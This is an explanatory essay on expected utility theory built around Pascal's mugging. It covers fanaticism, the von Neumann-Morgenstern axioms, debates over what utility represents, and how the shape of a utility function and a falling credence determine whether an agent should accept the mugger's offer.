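# Expected Utility Theory, Arbitrary Values and Pascal's Mugger

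## Pascal's mugger and the expected utility calculation

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies each number by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the largest total. Philosophers and economists apply the theory to everyday choices, such as whether to buy insurance or carry an umbrella. It places few limits on what an agent may care about, so two people can follow it and choose differently in the same situation. Its advice becomes hard to accept when an option carries a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because a large enough reward can outweigh almost any improbability.

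The best-known case of this kind is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a dialogue between a mugger who has forgotten his gun and a fictional Blaise Pascal. The mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man keeps his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal still declines. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks he is far less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100, since the man probably doesn't have 20,000. This reply is sensible, and it works as long as the probability Pascal assigns to being paid falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

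The mugger then changes what he is offering. He claims magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happy life, and asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to honour any promise, however extravagant. Pascal puts the chance that he has the powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will also keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this second figure before making a specific offer. The order matters because Pascal has by then committed himself to a probability that covers promises of every size.

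The arithmetic is short. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the deal exactly fair, since one chance in 10 quadrillion of that many days is worth one day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days instead:

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100$$

Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, and he gives up one day in exchange. He can find no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet, although he estimates only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of getting anything for it.

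The argument doesn't depend on these particular figures. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues the story with a gang of muggers who ask each victim for a probability and then set the offer accordingly. If the victim's probability is $p$ and the wallet is worth one day, a promise of more than $1/p$ days is enough to give handing it over the higher expected utility.

Before the magic comes up, Pascal agrees to a description of his values, and the calculation depends on it. His utility function is unbounded, so there is no limit to how good things can get. It is also linear in happy days, so 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. He is not risk-averse, and he does not value a happy day less because it comes later. The mugger says he could do without the last two facts, though they make things easier.

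The problem's name predates Bostrom's dialogue. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary notation. Yudkowsky worried that the stakes in such a story can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Bostrom's version replaces the threat with a reward and gives every quantity a definite size.

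### The quantities in the calculation

An outcome is a full description of one way things might turn out, covering everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a lottery ticket or the mugger's offer. The probabilities here are credences, which are the agent's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a common reading, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics works equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief the evidence warrants.

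A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome. If a prospect $P$ leads to outcomes $o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its expected utility is

$$EU(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, u(o_i)$$

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson illustrate the formula with a coin toss that pays ten dollars on heads and costs one dollar on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of $(0.5 \times 10) + (0.5 \times -1) = 4.5$. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so the person should bet.

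Pascal's choice has the same form. If he pays, he has a $10^{-16}$ chance of ending up $10^{18} - 1$ days better off and is otherwise one day worse off. The expected utility of paying is therefore 99, compared with 0 for walking away. Probability enters the formula only as a multiplier, so a large enough utility can offset a tiny probability. The formula has no separate term for how strange the favourable outcome is or how sure Pascal is of losing.

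### Expected value and expected utility

In Pascal's case, the utilities are numbers of happy days. Expected utility theory does not require this, and the difference matters a good deal.

Suppose that the amount of value an outcome has does not depend on how anyone ranks risky prospects. Rationality might then require maximising expected value, the probability-weighted sum of those amounts. A weaker rule would require only maximising the expectation of some utility function, which may or may not match the amounts of value. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, illustrates the difference with a choice in which only the number of lives an agent saves matters, and every life counts equally. It is natural to think that saving two lives is then twice as good as saving one. If so, an agent who maximises expected value must rank prospects by the expected number of lives saved,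 while one who maximises expected utility could instead rank them by the expected square root of that number.

The two agents can easily make different choices. Suppose one option saves 100 lives for certain, and another has a 5 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves none. The expected numbers of lives saved are 100 and 500, so the first agent gambles. The second agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, which gives the certain option an expected utility of 10 and the gamble 5, so this agent takes the certain option. Both agents prefer to save more lives and both maximise expected utility, but only the first is risk-neutral.

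*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example in which it seems right to leave people this freedom. A patient who values each remaining year of life equally must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years and one with a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The expected losses are 2 years and 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose the second. Yet few people would call a patient irrational for giving up two years to avoid the chance of losing 18.

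Whether expected utility theory allows this choice depends on what "utility" means. On one reading, a utility function measures how much the agent values each outcome, which turns expected utility theory back into expected value theory. The patient's utilities must then be linear in years, and the theory requires the second treatment. On the other reading, which is the usual one in contemporary decision theory, utilities are whatever numbers reproduce the agent's preferences between prospects. The function can then reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as how good the agent thinks the outcomes are, which makes the theory permissive enough to allow the choice.

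The mugger's offer shows how far the permission extends. Suppose an agent with Pascal's credence of $10^{-16}$ considers only the days at stake and maximises the expected square root of happy days. Keeping the wallet is worth 1, while the mugger's offer of $10^{18}$ days is worth $10^{9} \times 10^{-16} = 10^{-7}$, so the agent refuses. The mugger can still win by promising more than $10^{32}$ days, provided that the agent's credence does not change, which explains his remark that he did not need Pascal to be free of risk aversion. He cannot persuade an agent whose utility has a ceiling. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times one happy day, then at a credence of $10^{-16}$ his promise is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, however many days he offers.

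### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and permissivism

Philosophers now discuss the mugging as one instance of a general question about small probabilities. Fanaticism is the thesis that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, a rational agent must prefer that probability of some sufficiently great finite good to the sure good. As in the mugging, the sure good and the probability are fixed first, and the size of the prize can depend on both, so no single prize has to be large enough for every probability.

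"Fanaticism" sounds like a term of abuse, but it has become the ordinary label, even among defenders of the thesis. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, reads Bostrom's dialogue as an attempt to show that fanatical reasoning is absurd, and argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Wilkinson's thesis is about which prospect is better, while the definition above is about which preferences reason requires. The two are nearly equivalent for an agent who is trying to do what is best.

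Anti-fanaticism, the opposite requirement, holds that rational agents must give sufficiently small probabilities only limited weight, however great the stakes. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) formulates it as follows: there must be some good outcome and some probability such that the agent prefers getting that outcome for certain to having a chance, at that probability or lower, of any outcome at all. The thesis does not specify how small the probability must be, so an anti-fanatic could accept a one-in-a-million gamble and refuse a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble.

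Tarsney's example makes the anti-fanatical side attractive. A person can choose a hundred years of happy life for certain, or a gamble that gives a one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) chance of a still better life and otherwise brings instant death. Tarsney expects most people to think the sure life is the more rational choice, no matter how good the alternative is. Intuitions are less one-sided in moral cases with less extreme odds. Hájek and Jackson compare saving 1,000 people from malaria for certain with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion. The gamble saves 100,000 people in expectation, and some would find it appealing while others would think it reckless to let the thousand die.

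Both theses also have a version for losses. A fanatic about losses will accept a harm that is sure to happen to avoid any risk, however small, of a sufficiently terrible one. Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens mass killing, tests this version, and Bostrom's mugger tests the version for gains. An agent could be fanatical about losses but not gains, or the reverse, and Tarsney (2026) suspects that many people will find fanaticism about losses easier to accept.

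Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are both claims about what reason requires, so both can be false. Permissivism is the view that reason requires neither kind of preference. A permissivist may hold that a rational agent can prefer either the long shot or the sure good. Permissivism also allows for agents with gaps in their preferences, who neither prefer one option to the other nor regard the two as equal.

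Intuitions about the mugger do not clearly favour anti-fanaticism over permissivism. It is easy to confuse the thought that Pascal may keep his wallet with the thought that he must. According to Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the intuition is only that such long shots are "rationally optional": nobody has to give up a high probability of doing significant good for a vanishing probability of doing astronomical good, but someone who does so need not be irrational. The example of the hundred-year life depends on the stronger judgment that taking the gamble is a mistake. A reader can easily agree that the gamble is optional and still be unsure whether taking it is a mistake.

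### Why the mugging is not Pascal's Wager

All these definitions concern finite goods, which separates the mugging from Pascal's Wager, the argument it is named after. In the Wager, a person who wagers for God receives an infinite reward if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility however unlikely God's existence is, while not wagering has only finite expected utility.

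The Wager's force and its best-known defects both come from the infinite reward. The standard axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities. Even if one allows them, as Hájek and Jackson explain, the argument fails to single out wagering for God. Someone who resolves to wager only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery still has some chance of the infinite reward, and so has infinite expected utility too. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering outright.

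Bostrom's Pascal tries to escape by raising doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". When the quantities are finite, lowering the probability of a gain lowers its expected utility in proportion. If Pascal agreed to hand over the wallet only on the draw of one ticket in a million, his expected surplus would fall from 99 days to about a ten-thousandth of a day. Rejecting infinite utilities altogether is therefore not enough to answer the mugger.

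Another objection to the Wager applies less well to the mugging. Many gods are possible, including one who rewards only atheists, and if every reward is infinite it is easy to argue that they cancel out. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) proposes a similar "many muggers" reply. For each mugger who would reward payment, Pascal should consider another who would reward refusal. But finite expected values cancel only if they are equal. With $10^{18}$ days on each side, a difference of $10^{-18}$ between the two credences is worth a full day, which is as much as the wallet is worth, and a larger promise would make an even smaller difference decisive. Pascal has also just met a man who says he rewards payment. However weak that evidence is, Pascal would need a reason to think that it leaves the difference between his credences almost exactly unchanged.

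The mugging therefore works even without infinity, and the expected utilities are easy to calculate. According to the theory, Pascal ought to hand over his wallet, because his utilities are unbounded and linear. Someone with the same credences who also prefers more happy days to fewer, but whose utilities level off, ought to refuse. If both follow the theory correctly and still reach opposite decisions, is expected utility theory a sufficient account of what it is rational to do?

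## What a utility function represents

The significance of the disagreement between Pascal and the person whose utilities level off depends on where their utility functions come from. One of them may be making a mistake if utility is a quantity that an agent can get right or wrong, but there may be nothing to correct if it only represents which prospects an agent prefers.

The standard account starts from preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms ranks prospects by their expected utility under some utility function. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

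### The four axioms

The notation $A \preceq B$ means that the agent finds prospect $B$ at least as choiceworthy as prospect $A$, and $A \sim B$ means that the agent is indifferent between them. The gamble $pA + (1-p)B$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two prospects:

$$A \preceq B \ \text{ or } \ B \preceq A$$

Completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms. There are usually several ways to fill them. As Thoma explains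 in *Decision Theory*, each may produce a different utility function, so an agent with gaps has a family of utility functions.

Transitivity requires preferences to line up in an order:

$$\text{if } A \preceq B \text{ and } B \preceq C, \text{ then } A \preceq C$$

The usual defence is the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers $B$ to $A$, $C$ to $B$, and $A$ to $C$. Starting with $A$, they will trade it for $B$, trade $B$ for $C$, and then trade $C$ plus a small sum of money for $A$. They end up with $A$ again, minus the payment.

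Continuity requires that some probability can balance any good outcome against any bad one:

$$\text{if } A \preceq B \preceq C, \text{ then } pC + (1-p)A \sim B \text{ for some } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Continuity requires only that some chance of death be small enough to accept for $10. Many people feel that no odds could make that risk worthwhile, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. Continuity also bears on whether utility can grow without limit.

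Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two prospects have in common. For any prospect $C$ and any probability $p$ above zero,

$$A \preceq B \ \text{ if and only if } \ pA + (1-p)C \preceq pB + (1-p)C$$

For example, if two coin tosses both give a biscuit on tails, an agent who prefers tea to coffee must prefer the toss that gives tea on heads to the one that gives coffee on heads.

The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known challenge to independence in the 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options,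 so independence requires people to choose the same way in both. No utility function over these sums of money fits both preferences, yet many people see nothing irrational in holding both.

### From preferences to numbers

The theorem applies to any finite set of outcomes and all the gambles one can build from them. An agent's preferences between these gambles obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the gambles as the agent does.

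The proof also provides a way to find the utilities, often called the standard gamble. Give the best outcome $b$ a utility of 1 and the worst outcome $w$ a utility of 0. For any outcome $o$ in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between $o$ and a gamble on the two extremes. That probability is the utility of $o$:

$$o \sim u(o)\,b + (1-u(o))\,w$$

Suppose Maya's possible outcomes run from immediate death to 100 more years of happy life. An interviewer offers her a choice between 25 years for certain and a gamble that gives her 100 years with probability $p$ and immediate death otherwise. She takes the gamble when $p$ is 0.9 and refuses it when $p$ is 0.1. The interviewer narrows the range of $p$ until she is indifferent, which happens at 0.5, so 25 years has a utility of 0.5 for her. The interviewer then repeats the procedure for other lengths of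 life, and with a second person, Leo.

| Years for certain | Maya's point of indifference | Leo's point of indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 49 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Leo and Maya both prefer more years of life to fewer. Leo's utilities are linear in years, while Maya's follow the square root of years, so she needs much better odds than Leo before she will risk a moderately long life for a longer one.

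These answers determine what Maya must think of other prospects, such as a coin toss that gives her 25 years on heads and 81 on tails. She is indifferent between 25 years and a 50 per cent chance of 100, and between 81 years and a 90 per cent chance of 100. Independence allows her to put these gambles in place of the two prizes without making the toss better or worse. She then has a two-stage gamble whose only final results are 100 years and immediate death, and her overall chance of 100 years is

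$$(0.5 \times 0.5) + (0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.7$$

Maya is also indifferent between a 70 per cent chance of 100 years and 49 years for certain, so she must be indifferent between the coin toss and 49 years. By the same calculation, the toss is worth 0.53 to Leo. He prefers it to 49 years, which he values at only 0.49.

The substitution works for every prospect. If a prospect leads to outcomes $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, replacing each outcome with its equivalent gamble leaves an overall chance of the best outcome equal to

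$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,u(o_i)$$

This is the formula for expected utility. An agent who obeys the axioms prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, and therefore ranks prospects by their expected utility. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities in a two-stage gamble, not the number of stages.

The interviewer could have used numbers other than 0 and 1 for the two extremes. If $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does any function $u' = au + c$ in which $a$ is positive, just as both Celsius and Fahrenheit measure temperature. Multiplying Maya's utilities by 10 and adding 3 gives 25 years a utility of 8 and 49 years a utility of 10. The utility of 49 years is 1.4 times that of 25 years on the original scale, but 1.25 times on the new one. Because the ratio changes with the choice of scale, it doesn't describe anything about Maya.

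Ratios of utility differences are the same on every scale. Going from 0 to 25 years raises Maya's utility by 0.5 on the original scale and by 5 on the new one, while going from 25 to 49 years raises it by 0.2 and 2 respectively. The ratio is 5 to 2 on both scales, which means that Maya is indifferent between 25 years for certain and a gamble that gives her 49 years with probability 5/7 and immediate death otherwise.

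The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Maya's 0.7 and Leo's 0.49 do not mean that she would get more out of 49 years than he would. Even two people with identical preferences could differ in how good or bad they find the possible outcomes. One might see them as ranging from a living hell to a dream come true, and the other from quite bad to bad.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from preferences too. Savage's agents choose between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If an agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, Savage counts the agent as thinking that event more likely. If Pascal would rather stake a prize on 53 heads in a row than on the mugger keeping his word, but would choose the mugger over 54 heads in a row, then his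 credence in the mugger lies between about 0.6 and 1.1 in 10 quadrillion. If all the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. To get this result, Savage has to assume that agents have preferences between acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

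### Constructivists and realists

Philosophers disagree about which of the two readings of "utility" fits the numbers in Maya's column. In Thoma's terms, constructivists treat utilities as a mere summary of preferences, while realists think they measure something independent, such as the strength of a desire. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a similar disagreement about credences as one over the direction of explanation. Constructivists think the pattern of an agent's preferences explains the shape of the utility function, whereas realists think the agent's state of mind helps to explain the preferences.

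Realists also disagree about which quantity utility measures. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain. But if rationality required people to maximise their own expected pleasure, it could never be rational to give up some of their own happiness for somebody else's. Most modern realists therefore say it measures strength of desire, since a person can strongly desire another's happiness. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure how objectively good outcomes are, which need not match how much anyone wants them.

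Suppose Maya sincerely says that every year of life matters equally to her. A constructivist still assigns 25 years a utility of 0.5, because she is indifferent at that probability. A realist who believes her says that her utilities are linear, like Leo's, and that she is more cautious than he is.

The instruction to maximise expected utility therefore means different things on the two views. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes a wide-scope version, "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", from a narrow-scope version, "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation".

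Constructivists can only use the wide-scope version, which amounts to an instruction to obey the axioms. An agent who obeys them already maximises expected utility, and an agent who breaks them has no utility function to maximise. Suppose Maya gives the answers in the table but strictly prefers 49 years to the coin toss between 25 and 81. No utility function fits all these preferences, so she has to change at least one of them. The axioms do not determine which one, and this is partly why critics complain that the theorem gives no advice.

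Realists can use the more demanding narrow-scope version, which requires Maya to consider how strongly she wants each outcome and then choose the prospect with the highest expectation of that quantity. If she wants every year equally, she should prefer the coin toss, with its 53 expected years, to 49 years for certain. A realist can therefore accuse her of a mistake even though her preferences obey every axiom, because the utility function whose expectation she maximises is not the one that measures her desires.

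### Why realists must defend neutrality towards risk

The theorem alone does not support this accusation. Let $v(o)$ be the amount of value that a realist thinks outcome $o$ has for Maya. The axioms guarantee that she maximises the expectation of some function $u$, but not that $u$ matches $v$. If $v$ is the number of years, she satisfies all four axioms whether $u = \sqrt{v}$ or $u = v$. The realist needs the further premise that a rational agent is risk-neutral in $v$, meaning indifferent between a certain amount of value and any gamble with the same expected amount.

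An old argument for this premise is that someone who makes the same bet many times will very probably average close to its expected value. This is a good reason for a casino to care about expected value, but people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the circumstances differ each time. The argument is weaker still in the mugger's case, because at a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, Pascal would have to pay about 10 quadrillion such muggers before he could expect even one to keep his word.

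Thoma summarises an argument by Richard Pettigrew that does not depend on repetition. If utility captures everything an agent cares about, it seems reasonable for the agent to be guided by the best available estimate of each option's utility. Results by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti suggest that the best estimate is the expectation. For an estimate that weights the possibilities differently, some expectational estimate is closer to the truth whatever happens.

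A cautious agent can accept the claim about estimates and still refuse to base choices on them. Pascal's expected gain is 99 days, but he knows that he will either lose one day or gain almost $10^{18}$. Pettigrew's argument is incomplete without a reason for Pascal to care only about the estimate and not about how far the possible results are from it.

Buchak locates the gap in the idea that rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends. When an agent does not know which act will lead to which outcome, this idea does not determine what to do. Expected utility theory fills the gap by requiring the means that will do best on average, and that is a substantive claim. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a more permissive theory, on which agents can also be rational if they maximise risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose a prospect gives a better outcome $y$ with probability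 $p$ and a worse outcome $x$ otherwise. Its risk-weighted value is

$$u(x) + r(p)\,[u(y) - u(x)]$$

The function $r$ describes how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Consider a third person, Ines, whose utilities are simply numbers of years and whose risk function is $r(p) = p^2$. A chance $p$ of 100 years, with death otherwise, is worth $100p^2$ to her. She is therefore indifferent between 25 years and a 0.5 chance of 100, between 49 years and a 0.7 chance, and between 81 years and a 0.9 chance. These are exactly Maya's answers. But Ines values the coin toss between 25 and 81 years at

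$$25 + 0.25 \times (81 - 25) = 39$$

Ines would rather have 40 years for certain than the toss, while Maya thinks the toss is as good as 49 years. Ines breaks the independence axiom because she does not treat 25 years and the gamble she values equally as interchangeable when they are parts of a larger prospect. Expected utility theorists therefore regard her preferences as irrational, but Buchak does not. Maya and Ines give the same answers in the standard gamble, so its results count as utilities only if we assume that the person being interviewed obeys independence.

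### Can representation theorems ground the theory?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) raise a more general objection in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Philosophers have used representation theorems both to explain what credences and utilities are and to justify the claim that people ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither, because something can be represented as an expected utility maximiser without being one. In the same way, we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

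In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the representation theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before, and these no longer describe his state of mind.

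In a second example, Jones has a glass of aged whisky in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he actually believes and wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences as a whole match those of some possible expected utility maximiser, perhaps a puritanical one, he obeys all the axioms. The axioms alone therefore cannot show that he ought to drink the whisky.

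To close the gap, a defender of the theorem must assume that if an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe the agent's real credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg call this principle Representation Accuracy and argue that it faces a dilemma. If it is an empirical claim, it has no support, because real people regularly break the axioms and nobody has studied the minds of people who don't. If it is true by definition, the defined "utilities" need not be the desires we wanted a theory about, and the instruction to maximise expected utility would be empty, because everyone with utilities in this sense would do so automatically.

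The alternative representations can differ in more than notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a method for constructing some of them when the utility of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose an agent gives rain and sunshine a credence of 0.5 each. We can change the credences to 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for sunshine if we also multiply all utilities in the rain by 2 and all utilities in the sunshine by 2/3. Every act keeps its original expected utility, so the preferences stay the same even though the beliefs attributed to the agent have changed.

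The best reply comes from functionalism about the mind, which holds that wanting something is partly a matter of being disposed to prefer prospects that make it more likely. If Holmes prefers to keep Adler safe in every choice he could face, a functionalist will ask what makes it true that he wants her in danger. The link between preference and desire would then be part of our ordinary concept of desire, rather than an empirical guess or an arbitrary definition. Buchak adds that we interpret a person's preferences as a whole. Someone who usually gets up at seven to go running, and occasionally oversleeps, still counts as preferring to exercise in the morning. An agent can therefore have a utility function and sometimes fail to maximise its expectation, so the instruction to maximise expected utility has some content again.

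The reply succeeds only in part. Desires and beliefs are connected to much besides preference, including fear, anger and perception. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. People also break the axioms in regular ways, as in Allais's example, so a theory with a risk function may fit the whole pattern of their preferences better than expected utility theory does. Functionalism makes preferences good evidence about what people want, but it does not show that the utilities in the theorem correctly measure how much they want it.

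Constructivists can avoid the problem by giving up any claim about minds and saying only that rational agents choose as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this makes the theorem redundant, since the claim now means only that preferences should obey the axioms, which the argument assumed from the start. This objection seems too quick, because the four axioms do not obviously require an agent to weight each outcome in exact proportion to its probability, and we know from the proof that they do. Joyce (1999) goes further in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, holding that no decision theory is complete without a theorem that translates its overall requirement into constraints on individual beliefs and desires.

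Realists have more reason to look for a different foundation. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) proposes starting with credences that do not depend on preferences and using them to work out what an agent ought to prefer.

### Does utility represent what the agent values?

The common explanation that a utility function represents what the agent values is true for a constructivist only if "what the agent values" covers all of the agent's preferences between prospects. We cannot tell from Maya's choices how much of the shape of her utility function comes from how good she thinks extra years are and how much from her attitude to risk. A gamble has low expected utility because she would turn it down, so the utilities do not explain her choices.

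The sentence is informative for a realist who identifies utility with strength of desire, because it links the numbers to something that could explain Maya's choices. But it doesn't settle whether she ought to maximise their expectation, and the word "simply" makes that question easy to miss. On Broome's view, the sentence is false as it stands, because utility measures how good outcomes are, and an agent may value the wrong things.

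Pascal's concession that his utility is unbounded and linear in happy days also means different things on the two readings. For a constructivist, it means that for any number $N$, Pascal is indifferent between one happy day for certain and a one-in-$N$ chance of $N$ happy days. If he would refuse some of these trades, he has described his utility function wrongly, and he can withdraw the description before the mugger makes an offer. For a realist, it means only that each extra day is worth as much as the one before. Pascal can believe this and still ask why he should maximise the expected number of days.

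## How the answer depends on values and probabilities

Pascal handed over his wallet after agreeing that his utility was linear in happy days. To see how much that assumption mattered, we can change only the utility function and keep the rest of the offer fixed. Suppose an agent expects 10,000 more happy days, a little over 27 years. The mugger asks for one of them and promises $D$ extra days in return. The agent's credence that the mugger will deliver is $10^{-16}$, as in Bostrom's dialogue, and for now we assume it doesn't depend on how much he promises.

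An agent with utility function $u$ gains by accepting if

$$10^{-16}\,[u(9{,}999 + D) - u(9{,}999)] > u(10{,}000) - u(9{,}999)$$

The left side is the expected gain in utility, and the right side is the utility of the day the agent gives up.

### One offer, four utility functions

| Utility of $d$ days | Utility of the day given up | Smallest promise the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 1 | about $10^{16}$ days |
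| $\sqrt{d}$ | about 0.005 | about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ days |
| $\ln d$ | about 0.0001 | about $e^{10^{12}}$ times the present 10,000 days |
| $1 - e^{-d/k}$ | depends on $k$ | none, unless $k$ is above about $10^{16}$ days |

The linear agent needs one expected day to replace the day it gives up, so the prize must be $10^{16}$ days. For the square-root agent, the day is worth about 0.005, so the prize must be worth $0.005 / 10^{-16} = 5 \times 10^{13}$, and squaring that gives $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ days. The earlier figure of $10^{32}$ days was larger because it left out the days the agent already had, and losing one day out of 10,000 is a much smaller sacrifice for this agent than losing its only day.

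The logarithmic agent cares about proportional changes in its remaining days. Losing one day in 10,000 lowers its utility by about 0.0001, so the prize must multiply its remaining days by $e^{10^{12}}$. That number has about 434 billion digits, but it is finite, and the mugger can name it.

The fourth function has a ceiling of 1, which it approaches but never reaches. A common factor cancels from both sides of the inequality, leaving

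$$10^{-16}\,(1 - e^{-D/k}) > 1 - e^{-1/k}$$

The left side stays below $10^{-16}$ for every $D$. When $k$ is large, the right side is very close to $1/k$. If $k$ is less than about $10^{16}$ days, the agent would therefore give up more than any promise could be worth. The agent's 10,000 days have dropped out of the calculation, so the result is the same for someone with more or less time left.

The number $k$ measures how slowly extra days lose their value. Each further $k$ days of life reduces the value of one more day to about 37 per cent of what it was. If $k$ is 10,000, even the best promise is worth only a trillionth of the day the mugger wants, so the agent refuses. If $k$ is $10^{17}$, the agent's utility is still bounded, but the agent accepts a promise of about $1.05 \times 10^{16}$ days, hardly more than the linear agent demands.

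The first three rows are instances of a general result. The utility of the price divided by the agent's credence is finite, and an unbounded utility function eventually exceeds any finite number, so some promise is always large enough to outweigh the price. This holds for any fixed credence above zero and any unbounded utility function, however slowly it rises.

With a bounded function, the outcome depends on how far the agent is from its ceiling relative to how much the mugger asks for. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* imagines an agent with a ceiling of 20 billion units whom the mugger asks for 20. This agent is safe as long as its credence in his promise stays below one in a billion. The mugger can also ask for less, which works well if the ceiling is high but is pointless if the agent is already at it. If he asks for one second instead of one day, $k$ needs to be only about $1.2 \times 10^{11}$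 days for some promise to succeed. An agent whose $k$ is a trillion days would therefore give up a second for a large enough promise, but no promise would persuade it to give up a day.

### Letting the credence fall

So far the mugger has been able to raise his promise without becoming less believable. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares this to a game in which you name a number $n$, I then name a number $m$, and I win if $m$ times $1/n$ is more than 1. Few people would agree to go first, but Pascal did when he stated his credence before hearing the promise. The natural remedy is for him to hear the promise first.

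Let $p(D)$ be the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver $D$ days if he promises them. The agent can refuse every offer if, for all $D$,

$$p(D) \le \frac{u(10{,}000) - u(9{,}999)}{u(9{,}999 + D) - u(9{,}999)}$$

For the linear agent, this means that $p(D)$ can never be more than $1/D$. The square-root agent needs a credence below roughly $0.005/\sqrt{D}$ when the promise is large, and the logarithmic agent needs one below roughly $0.0001/\ln(D/10{,}000)$. The faster an agent's utility levels off, the less sceptical it has to be to refuse. If the promise is $10^{18}$ days, the three agents can refuse at credences up to $10^{-18}$, $5 \times 10^{-12}$ and about 3 in a million respectively.

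*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that as the reward grows, credence should fall exactly in proportion, not faster. Suppose the mugger splits a 20-dollar deal into 2,000 one-penny deals. If credence falls faster than the reward grows, the agent might accept all the small deals but refuse the large one, though the total at stake is the same. But the two cases involve different claims about the mugger, and someone can reasonably trust a stranger to honour small debts while doubting that he has a fortune.

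A more serious difficulty comes from the mugger's original question, which was how likely he was to honour any promise, however large. If Pascal gives a credence of $10^{-16}$ to the hypothesis that the mugger would keep every promise, he must give at least that credence to the mugger keeping each particular promise, since the hypothesis implies it. His credence can fall towards zero as the promises grow only if he gives no credence at all to the hypothesis that the mugger is honest and has unlimited powers.

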